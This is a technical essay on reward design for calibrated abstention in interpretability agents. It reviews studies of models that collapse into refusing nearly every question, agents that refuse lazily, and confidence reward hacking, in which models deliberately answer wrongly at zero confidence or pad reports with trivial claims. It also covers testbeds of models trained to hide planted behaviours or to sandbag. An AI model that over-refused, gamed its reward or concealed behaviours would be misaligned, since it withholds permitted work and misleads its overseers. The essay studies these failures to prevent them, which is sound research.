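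A weaker model should abstain more, so the third column proves little by itself. The last column is more worrying because it shows that models that started below 50% accuracy lost correct answers, while those that started above it gained them. The worst-affected model lost about half of the answers it had been getting right. A low starting accuracy makes over-refusal likely but doesn't guarantee total refusal, which none of these runs reached.

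*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports a similar split on multiple-choice medical questions. After training with the three-way reward, a 2-billion-parameter model that started at 47% accuracy abstained on 78% of questions, while a 4-billion-parameter model that started at 68% abstained on 16%. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining to 0.3, the smaller model abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

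The four activation oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested named the secret word 22% to 43% of the time, so all four would start training below the threshold.

### Rewards that depend on the sampled answers

The remedy in *KARL* makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers sampled for the same question. Abstaining earns 1 if no sampled answer is correct and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one is. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so one of these questions has no effect on training if none of its sampled answers is correct. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

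On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ordinary three-way reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers rose from 11.9% to 26.3%, but wrong ones rose from 5.1% to 24.2%. Gao and colleagues report a large improvement on an existing reliability score, which also penalizes abstaining too much. But if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the Qwen model scores higher with the ordinary reward.

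The new reward also lowers the threshold for making a claim. In a group of eight where the other seven reports all make a claim, abstaining has the higher expected reward only if $(1-p)^7 > p$, which means $p$ below about 0.2. That threshold may suit a trivia model, which should try to recall whatever it can. But an interpretability agent that picks from a short list of common roles will often have a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, so this reward would encourage it to guess.

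*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the three-way reward and adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones, while keeping the threshold at 0.5. TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The added term has no effect when every report in a group abstains, so it couldn't help a model that had already collapsed into always abstaining.

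A model can also fail to learn to abstain, because training can't reward an abstention that the model never samples. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain correctness reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. The smaller model that Jha and colleagues trained almost never wrote "I don't know" on open-ended maths problems before training, and reinforcement learning alone didn't teach it to. An interpretability agent may need some example abstentions before training starts.

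### Moving the decision out of training

Che and colleagues propose a more basic repair, which is to stop the agent from abstaining during training. It always makes its best claim and reports a confidence $q$. Once the agent is in use, a separate program withholds any claim with a confidence below the threshold. With $z = 1$ for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = \alpha z + 1 - (q - z)^2$$

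With $\alpha = 1$, this is the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues plus a constant. Che and colleagues argue for a larger $\alpha$. When the agent reports its true probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $(\alpha - 1)p + p^2$ plus a constant, and its slope is $\alpha - 1 + 2p$. If $\alpha = 0$, the slope is negative for every $p$ below 0.5, so the agent gains by getting its hard claims wrong more often and reporting low confidence in them. If $\alpha = 1$, the slope is zero at $p = 0$, so an agent that is always wrong and reports this has no incentive to improve. The slope is positive for every $p$ when $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and Che and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$.

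This avoids the collapse because the agent reports a confidence every time. The push on $q$ is $2(p - q)$, with no factor of $P(1-P)$ to shrink it. If the agent reports 0.05 for a claim with a 0.95 chance of being right, the upward push is strong, at 1.8. Under the three-way reward, learning stops when the agent is this overcautious.

This reward raised accuracy from 43% to 69% on the mix of questions that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse everything. Coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. The 7B model finished with 94% accuracy and 98% coverage, again in a single run.

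In these experiments, a small added component calculated the confidence from the model's internal state after the model had read the question, so the model did not write the number itself. An interpretability agent's confidence would have to be measured after its experiments, because an earlier measurement would reflect only how hard the question looked. Written confidence has not been tested in this exact set-up, but the results of Damani and colleagues with $\alpha = 1$ suggest that it can work.

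The repair also lets people use the same interpretability agent with different thresholds, whereas the three-way reward fixes one threshold for everyone during training. A researcher choosing which attention head to study next might accept claims at 0.5, while someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might want 0.95. The main drawback is that users can't tell from a number below the threshold what evidence was missing.

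### Agents that give up early

An agent that gathers its own evidence has an extra reason to abstain, because giving up takes less work than investigating. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this "lazy refusal" in a Qwen2.5-7B-based agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for refusing, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than $r$.

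With a refusal reward of $r = 0.05$, the agent should have answered any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right, but it refused 99.9% of the time. With $r = 0$ it answered nearly every question and got 49% right, so it was capable of learning the task. The refusal reward prevented this because refusing earned a small reward every time, while searching earned nothing until the agent became good at it. The training used no KL penalty. Setting a low threshold is therefore not enough to stop an agent that starts out unskilled from learning to refuse almost everything.

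First training the agent on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model prevented the total collapse. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the refusal reward for each question. They estimated the agent's chance of success $p_i$ by running a version that never abstained, raised any estimate below 0.05 to that level, and set the basic reward for refusing to

$$r_i = 1 - p_i^{\gamma}$$

They call $\gamma$ the "courage" factor. At $\gamma = 1$, refusing a question with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.7, and the agent does better by answering only when its chance of success is above 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing the same question earns 0.21, and that threshold falls to about 0.25. During training, a second adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

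These are the averages over three sets of questions, all with the agent that had first learned from successful searches:

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The adjusted reward did better than the fixed reward of 0.2 on both accuracy measures, by four points on one and one point on the other. The gain is useful, but it comes from one small model, and someone still has to choose $\gamma$.

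Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a much less predictable effect. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while the agent with prior search training refused 2%. Training interpretability agents on null cases would probably also require a reward that accounts for abstaining.

### When to run another experiment

An agent's chance of success on a question also changes as it works. If abstaining always earns a reward of 0, an interpretability agent that abstains before its first patching run earns as much as one that abstains after five careful rounds.

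In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study when a model should stop partway through a maths problem. They train a small network that uses the model's internal state at each token to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. The model stops when this estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When allowed to abstain on 90% of attempts, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method.

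This rule can make an agent stop too soon, because the value of continuing is calculated as if the agent could not abstain later. Suppose the earlier agent, with a 0.6 chance of being right about head 2.6 and a penalty of 4.5, could run one more patching experiment. The experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the agent had to make the claim whatever the result, it would lose 1.2 on average by continuing, so it should stop. But if it makes the claim after a positive result and abstains otherwise, it is right with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ and wrong with probability $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. Its expected reward is then $0.48 - 0.04 \times 4.5 = 0.30$, so the experiment is worth running if the reward deducted for running it is less than 0.30.

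In general, if $p'$ is the agent's probability after the experiment and $k$ is the cost, the agent should run it when

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,(1+\lambda)p' - \lambda)\bigr] - k \;>\; \max(0,\,(1+\lambda)p - \lambda)$$

This looks only one experiment ahead, and sometimes two experiments are worth running together when neither is worth running alone. Davidov and colleagues' rule can miss this benefit, which they call the "option value of waiting". They prove that their rule beats checking at a fixed point if a poor attempt never recovers before that point, but interpretability agents often do recover. For example, a crashed patching run makes the investigation look hopeless until the agent fixes the code, so a stopping rule shouldn't treat a crash as evidence against the claim.

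An experiment that can't change the decision has no value under this formula, however easy it is to run. If the likely results would only move the agent's confidence from 0.6 to 0.55 or 0.65, it should abstain now or find a better test. The formula requires the agent to predict what each experiment would show if the claim were true and if it were false. Gogleva and colleagues found that models are poor at this step, so a trainer might do better to use finished investigations to estimate the value of continuing, as Davidov and colleagues do. No one seems to have tried either approach on an interpretability agent.

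### What an abstention should contain

A reader can't tell from a bare "I don't know" about head 2.6 whether the agent ran ten experiments or none. The search agent that Zhang and colleagues trained has a better format for refusals. It answers "not enough information" but must still fill in fields for its reasoning and the documents it relied on. During training, a language model scores whether the cited documents cover every fact needed for the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant ones. The agent therefore gets some credit for a good search, separate from its reward for answering or refusing.

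Besides citing its experiments, an interpretability agent should name the one that would settle the question, since the reader may have the time or computing power to run it. For head 2.6, an abstention might contain the following, where only the attention figure is real:

- **Claim withheld:** the head's only role is to copy the previous token.
- **Evidence:** the previous token got the most attention in 42% of 150 passages. Two patching runs on gift prompts gave opposite results.
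- **Reason:** conflicting evidence.
- **Confidence:** 0.4, below the threshold of 0.82.
- **Next experiment:** patch the head on 50 passages with repeated phrases, and patch five unrelated heads for comparison. The claim predicts a drop of at least 0.1 in the probability of the correct word. A drop no larger than for the unrelated heads would count against it.

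## How agents can game a confidence reward

Even if a trainer could grade every claim in an agent's report correctly, the agent could still collect reward without learning more about the target model, because it decides how hard to try and which claims to make.

### Wrong answers on purpose

A pure Brier score does not penalize a wrong claim made with confidence 0. An agent that is unsure about head 2.6 can therefore avoid a penalty by making a claim it knows is false, such as that the head translates English into Welsh, and reporting confidence 0. This is confidence reward hacking: earning a high confidence reward by deliberately answering wrongly or giving up, and reporting confidence near zero.

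An extra point for correctness, as in RLCR, can prevent this, but only if the Brier penalty is not too large beside it. Let $w$ be the weight on the penalty, so that the reward is $z - w(q-z)^2$. An agent that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being correct earns on average

$$p - w\,p(1-p)$$

With $w = 1$ this is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. With $w = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. An honest claim with a 0.4 chance of being right earns −0.08, while the claim about Welsh earns 0. In general, the agent does better by giving up when $p$ is below $1 - 1/w$.

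The agent can answer the easy questions properly and get only the hard ones wrong on purpose, and its confidence will be accurate on both.

### A test for the reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards prevent this. An agent that reports confidence $q$ receives $f(q)$ if its answer is correct and $g(q)$ if it is wrong. To prevent this kind of gaming, the expected reward must be highest when the agent reports $q = p$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward for that honest report, $M(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, must also never fall as $p$ rises.

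Honest reporting requires the effects of a small change in confidence to cancel at $q = p$:

$$p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$$

Differentiating $M(p)$ and removing these terms leaves

$$M'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

More skill never lowers the expected reward as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, the reward for a correct answer, $f$, never falls as confidence increases, and the reward for a wrong answer, $g$, never rises, so the gap $f - g$ is smallest at zero confidence. A trainer using a proper rule therefore only needs to check that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near 0.

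RLCR with weight 1 just passes, because correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at confidence 0. With weight 2 it fails, because a correct answer at confidence 0 earns −1, less than the 0 that a wrong one earns. The pure Brier score fails by the same margin.

By this test, giving up never earns more than an honest attempt under RLCR with weight 1. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues blamed reward hacking when RLCR at this weight halved their search agent's accuracy, but the cause may instead be the weak incentive to improve when $p$ is low, which Che and colleagues pointed out.

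The test also covers only the confidence reward. If a trainer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each tool call, an investigation with 14 calls loses 0.14, while an agent that gives up and makes up a false claim without running anything loses nothing. Giving up then earns more reward than investigating whenever $p^2$ is below 0.14, or $p$ is below about 0.37, even with weight 1.

Some trainers may want an agent to give up when it is unlikely to be correct. Tan and colleagues suggest picking a threshold $t$ and subtracting $f(t)$ from the reward for correct answers and $g(t)$ from the reward for wrong ones. But the agent will then give up even at some probabilities above $t$. With RLCR at weight 1, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $(p-t)^2$, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns $t^2$. The agent therefore does better by giving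 up whenever $p$ is below $2t$. A trainer who wants it to give up when $p$ is below 0.3 should set $t$ to 0.15.

### Hacking in training runs

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA. HotpotQA-Modified follows Damani and colleagues in removing paragraphs: easy questions keep both relevant ones, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both. The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation, so it can't explain the results. These are the accuracies after training:

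| Reward | Passes the test? | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 67.4% | 42.4% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | No | 63.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | No | 67.1% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
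| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | Yes | 66.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The model trained with the Brier score alone and the one trained with the log score alone both learned to get everything wrong. Both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 on BigMath, the lowest in the comparison, so a trainer who tracked only calibration would have picked them as the best.

The hacking with weight 2 on HotpotQA-Modified would be harder to notice. The model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for an agent that gives up when it is unlikely to succeed. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy could rise during such a run, which would hide the problem. A trainer should therefore track accuracy separately for each difficulty level.

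The theory is less good at predicting when a model will discover the trick. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained with weight 2 was right only 32% of the time, so giving up would have earned more reward on many of those questions, yet it did almost as well as the model trained for correctness alone. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed under the same reward, even on the easy questions. Perhaps the model improved fast enough on BigMath for honest answers to earn more before it learned to give up. Tan and colleagues leave the question open. Their tests on two other small models largely agreed with the theory.

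By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An interpretability agent that wrote this about head 2.6 would look cautious, but it could be hiding an answer. A trainer could check by requiring the agent to make its best claim and measuring how often it was right, as Che and colleagues did with models that had learned to refuse everything.

### Rewards that lean towards high or low confidence

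Many rewards pass the test, but they penalize honest mistakes about confidence differently. Under the Brier score, overstating a probability by 0.2 lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues also tried rewards that treat the two errors differently. One of them, the Brier-log hybrid, gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.6, reporting 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while reporting 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. Another family of rewards penalizes underconfidence more than overconfidence.

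All these rewards are proper, so an agent that knew its exact chance of being right would report it under any of them. The lean matters when the agent is unsure of that chance or training stops early. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived the RLCR reward from a model in which each reader relies on a claim only if the agent's confidence is above that reader's threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes the test can be derived from some mix of such readers, plus an optional bonus for correctness. The hybrid gives more weight to readers with high thresholds.

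The rewards' leans towards overconfidence or underconfidence affected reported confidence roughly as expected. On the hardest third of BigMath, accuracy was 31% to 33% under all the rewards that pass the test. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 29 percentage points under one of the rewards that lean towards overconfidence, by 19 under the Brier reward with weight 1, and by 11 under one that leans towards underconfidence. On the easiest third, average confidence was 12 points below accuracy under the same underconfidence-leaning reward and 9 points below under the Brier reward.

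The hybrid reward, which leans furthest towards underconfidence, reduced accuracy on DeepMath from 42% to 26%, and from 53% to 33% on the easy questions. Such a lean otherwise seems attractive for interpretability agents, because they will face harder questions in use than in training. Since a model can't gain reward by giving up, a more likely cause of the drop is that the hybrid offers little reward for improving when $p$ is low, about half as much as the Brier reward. A model may therefore fail to learn even when its reward passes the test and gives it no incentive to fail.

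### Choosing which claims to make

The analysis so far assumes that someone else sets the question. An agent that writes an explanation chooses its own claims, which gives it another way to earn reward. The following calculation applies the RLCR reward to whole reports and is not a published result.

Suppose the agent can make one informative claim, that head 2.6 copies the previous token, with a 0.6 chance of being right. If the agent honestly reports a confidence of 0.6, its expected reward for the claim is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The agent can also make trivial claims, such as "head 2.6 is an attention head", which are certain to be right and get a reward of 1 each.

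| Report | Total reward | Average reward per claim |
|---|---|---|
| The informative claim | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The informative claim and one trivial claim | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| The informative claim and nine trivial claims | 9.36 | 0.94 |
| One trivial claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent can game a confidence reward without misstating its confidence. If the trainer adds up the rewards for individual claims, the agent gains by padding the report with extra claims. If the trainer averages them, the agent gains by leaving out informative claims.

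The agent can also weaken a claim without making it trivial. If one claim implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true, so it earns at least as much reward. In the sample report on head 2.6, the claim "The previous token gets the most attention in at least a third of passages" has a confidence of 0.98 and would earn 0.96. Changing "at least a third of passages" to "at least one passage" would raise the reward to 1. A different proper scoring rule can't fix this, because proper scoring rules only reward accurate probabilities for the claims the agent submits.

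Nobody has trained an interpretability agent this way, but research on factual writing shows similar behaviour. A common measure of factual accuracy splits a text into claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can easily score above 80% on this measure by repeating obvious facts in different words, for example that a footballer plays football and belongs to a squad.

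In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw padding emerge as they trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long answers, using web search to check each claim. Their rewards combined the share of claims that were supported (precision), the number of supported claims (detail), and a language model's judgment of whether the answer was better than the original model's (relevance).

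| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers judged better than the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the reward for detail made the answers both more accurate and more detailed, but a separate judge rated them worse. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. An agent with nothing to report on head 2.6 could similarly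 fill its report with facts about attention heads in general.

### Vague claims

Activation oracles can give vague answers even without a confidence reward to encourage them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli and colleagues, reports tests in which about half of the answers were generic. In one example, the target model was working through a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. When asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle answered "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions". A fair grader might well mark this as correct, so the answer could score close to the maximum under a confidence reward.

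Counting errors also makes a more specific oracle look worse. When Bauer and colleagues replaced part of the training data with questions that called for more concrete answers, the oracle's hallucination score got worse at first. They think this happened because the oracle made more specific claims, so more of its mistakes counted as hallucinations. Later training changes improved the score. A trainer who had rewarded low hallucination from the start might have rejected the new data and kept the vaguer oracle.

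A less specific claim is sometimes the right one. If an agent's experiments show that head 2.6 copies an earlier token but not which one, it should say only that. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) expresses uncertainty this way, rewriting doubtful answers in more general terms so that they are more often correct. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) chooses the most precise wording that the evidence supports for each claim. It warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, so it recommends reporting both how specific the claims are and how many of them are supported. An interpretability agent should likewise earn a higher reward for a precise claim than for a vague one when the evidence supports both.

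### Remedies and their costs

**Questions fixed by the verifier.** The trainer can write the claims and ask the agent only for probabilities. One claim about head 2.6 might be "the previous token gets the most attention in more than half of passages". Because the agent doesn't write the claims, it can't pad them, leave any out, or make one false on purpose. Even the Brier score alone then can't be gamed, since the agent can reduce its expected loss only by getting better evidence or using it better.

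*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach to long factual answers and prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. Torrielli and colleagues' forced-choice results also support using fixed options.

An agent scored on a fixed set of questions gets no reward for finding something nobody thought to ask about, though such discoveries are much of the reason for using an agent. The questions may also reveal what to look for. A trainer could hide them until the agent has finished its experiments, but an agent that made a useful discovery outside their scope would then score badly.

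**Credit for informativeness.** Jiang and colleagues give each claim a weight of $-\log b$, where $b$ is the probability of the claim given only facts that hold for every case, such as "this person exists". They also remove claims that imply one another. Under this method, an interpretability agent would get almost no credit for a claim that follows from "this is an attention head", and ten paraphrases of the same claim would count once. *LoVeC* (2025) combines a confidence reward for each statement in a long answer with a separate reward for informativeness.

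Another option, which no one seems to have tested on these agents, is to reward the improvement over a baseline. Suppose a second model, without access to the experiments, gives the claim a probability $b$. The reward is

$$(b - z)^2 - (q - z)^2$$

The expected reward for an honest agent is $(p - b)^2$. A trivial claim scores 0 because both models assign it a probability of 1. If the baseline $b$ is 0.2, the claim that head 2.6 copies the previous token scores 0.16 at $p = 0.6$. The agent is also rewarded for ruling out a plausible hypothesis, which is useful work.

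An agent can earn a high reward for a surprising but irrelevant fact. "The head's average attention to the third token was 0.137" might have a baseline of 0.01 and be certain after one measurement, so it would earn 0.98, far more than the claim about what the head does. Chen and colleagues needed a relevance reward to deal with such facts, and even that was not enough when they weighted detail heavily. A relevance reward also requires a judge, and the agent can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

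The trainer can set a minimum coverage rule that requires at least one claim on each of several topics, such as where the head attends, what effect patching it has, and what role it plays. This stops the agent from dropping all its difficult claims, and it would also expose an agent that had learned to abstain on everything. However, the agent can still make the weakest claim allowed on each topic, so the trainer also needs a standard for how specific a claim must be.

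A minimum number of claims also forces the agent to make claims when it has no good evidence. If two patching runs gave opposite results, the agent should be able to abstain from saying what patching does. Counting low-confidence claims toward the minimum would keep the report honest, but the reader would have more weak claims to sort through. Setting the minimum across a batch of heads would let the agent abstain more often on difficult ones, though it could then use its abstentions to skip the heads that take the most work.

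The log score fails the test because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. Tan and colleagues limited the penalty by clipping the lowest confidence the model could write to 1/202. They also reduced the weight on the log score to about 0.19, so that a correct answer at that confidence earned 0 and a wrong one slightly less. These changes made the reward safe over the range of confidences the model could use, and accuracy on all four datasets stayed close to that from training on correctness alone.

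Clipping itself removes little information for the reader, because it only merges probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The smaller weight may do more harm, because it weakens the incentive to be calibrated. On the hardest third of BigMath, ECE was 0.30 with this reward and 0.19 with the Brier reward at weight 1. Clipping also doesn't discourage padding, since a trivial claim would still earn 0.99998 under RLCR even if confidence were capped at 0.995.

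## Planted testbeds as a source of training labels

All the rewards above assume that a trainer can mark an agent's claims right or wrong. Nobody can do this with certainty for head 2.6, because nobody designed it. A trainer can avoid this problem with a planted testbed, a model or function that researchers built with a known mechanism or behaviour, so the correct answers are known before the agent runs any experiments.

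### Which claims each testbed can mark

The simplest testbed, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), treats its targets as black boxes. It contains more than 2,000 small functions, such as one that maps a country to its capital but returns "undefined" for South American countries. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the rule. For numerical functions, the agent also writes code, which the researchers run against the real function. For some written descriptions, they use a looser test. A language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function. The description "country to capital" would pass if the function's pair was Germany and Berlin, even though it misses the South American exception. The best agent in 2023 failed on 48% of the functions.

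Such labels can't mark a claim about an attention head. For that, researchers need a network whose parts have known jobs. A tool called Tracr makes one by compiling a short program directly into a transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 is. But most of the compiled weights are zero, so the result looks little like a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 networks to work internally the way known programs do. Their method has three steps:

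1. Assign each variable in the program to a component of the network, and leave some components unassigned.
2. Run the program and the network on one input, but replace one variable, and the component assigned to it, with the values they take on a different input. Train the network to give the same output as the program.
3. Replace unassigned components in the same way, and penalize the network if its output changes.

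Earlier work lacked the third step, so a network that should compute $3x + 2$ could pass the second step while an unassigned component did part of the calculation. The third step gives a trainer labels both for heads that belong to the circuit and for heads that don't. These labels hold only for the task's own inputs, and an unassigned head may still add a constant to the output. An agent that deletes such a head could see the output shift, conclude that the head matters, and be penalized for a reasonable inference.

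Khan and colleagues built their benchmark on 84 of these networks. They traced each of the 163 components back to the program variable it implements, then gave it one of five role tags and a short description. Their agent scored as follows with four underlying models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
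| Quality of description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The tags are easy to grade but coarse. Since 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, an agent that always gave that tag would score 0.44. The descriptions are more informative, but grading them requires a judge. Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges and kept the lower of the two scores, which had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 with human ratings.

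They also removed the validation stage, so the agent's first hypothesis went straight into its report. Tag accuracy fell only from 0.74 to 0.70 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.79 to 0.73 with Claude, and it rose slightly with Qwen. A trainer who scored only the tags would therefore reward a good first guess almost as much as a tested claim, even with a perfect answer key.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted decision rules instead of circuits. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Every input lists ten fields, such as price and colour, and the rule depends on one to four of them. Because the rule is known, it gives exact labels for claims like "the decision depends on the price" and for predictions of the model's decisions on new inputs. Given only ten examples of a fine-tuned model's decisions, a language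 model correctly predicted 94% of new decisions when the rule used one field and 57% when it used four.

Secret-word models support an even simpler label, because the oracle either names the word or doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on models that conceal the user's gender and on models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, where accuracy was 59%. Torrielli and colleagues showed that such labels are good enough to measure calibration. However, the labels only cover what a model is hiding and don't describe how it computes anything.

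*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the testbed closest to real auditing, but its labels are the least exact. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and then makes ten predictions. It succeeds if a language model judges that any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target, and 58.0% with the best extra tool. But Llama also has quirks that nobody planted, so an agent can report a real behaviour and still be marked wrong.

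### What a testbed for calibration would have to add

Researchers built these testbeds to compare tools and agents. Training an agent to report how well its evidence supports a claim also requires null cases, in which nothing was planted or the evidence can't settle the question. It also requires evidence that ranges from weak to strong, limits on how many experiments the agent may run, and enough variety that the agent can't memorise the answers.

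| Testbed | Null cases | Evidence and budget | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Schwettmann and colleagues | Some: the agent looks for a corrupted range of inputs, which most functions lack | Noise in 15% of the basic numerical functions | Over 2,000 functions |
| Trained circuits, Gupta and colleagues | Heads outside the circuit | No agent budget, since the testbed compares circuit-finding methods | 86 networks |
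| Circuit explanation, Khan and colleagues | None: every component has a role | Three rounds of hypotheses, five attempts at running code per stage | 163 components, five tags |
| Decision rules, Zhong and colleagues | Six to nine irrelevant fields per model | 3 to 50 examples | 720 models, with a new rule sampled for each |
| Secret words, Karvonen and colleagues | None | One question about a set of activations | 20 words |
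| Hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues | None: every model hides something | 25,000 tokens of the agent's own writing | 14 behaviours |

An explainer trained only on cases where there is something to find can learn to always report a finding. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on across hundreds of models with planted behaviours. When attached to a new model, the add-on makes that model describe its own hidden behaviour. An agent using it scored 59% on the hidden-behaviour benchmark, the best result reported on it so far. But on models that lacked the behaviours seen in training, the add-on tended to falsely report behaviours from the training set. Shenoy and colleagues suggest calibration or abstention as a possible fix.

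People make this mistake too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming and give a probability for each. In the first phase, the team flagged all three harmless models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) also includes harmless models, because in practice an auditor doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Its auditing agent gives each model a risk score, which a trainer could turn into a probability.

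TrojAI, a US government research programme on networks that someone has secretly tampered with, had already used planted labels, null cases and a proper score together. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes how competitors received networks labelled clean or poisoned and built detectors that output a probability of poisoning. The organisers scored that probability with cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the logarithmic scoring rule. However, the detectors gave only one number per network, and the score was used as an evaluation measure. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that the clean networks, which served as null cases, sometimes had natural weaknesses that resembled planted ones and caused false alarms.

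*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making null models by randomising a network's weights or shuffling its labels. A researcher applies the same interpretability method to the real network and to $B$ null ones, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models whose explanation fits at least as well}}{1 + B}$$

If 4 of 99 null models give an equally good explanation, $\hat p$ is 0.05. This measures how surprising the result would be if there were nothing to explain. It is a useful check, but it isn't the probability that the claim is true. Language models with random weights are also poor training items on their own, because they write nonsense, and an agent could learn to abstain on nonsense without learning to judge evidence. Heads outside a circuit are harder to dismiss, and the networks that Khan and colleagues used already contain them.

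The decision-rule models allow a better kind of null case. One baseline from Zhong and colleagues samples many possible rules, keeps those that fit all the examples, and combines their votes on new inputs. A trainer could use the same method to estimate how strongly the examples support a claim. If 300 of 1,000 surviving rules use the price, the right confidence that the decision depends on price is about 0.3, whether or not the planted rule uses it. The trainer could then score the agent against 0.3 instead of a 0 or 1 that partly reflects luck. This works only if the sampler draws rules in the same proportions as the benchmark, and it accounts for evidence from the examples but not from interpretability tools. Nobody seems to have trained an agent this way.

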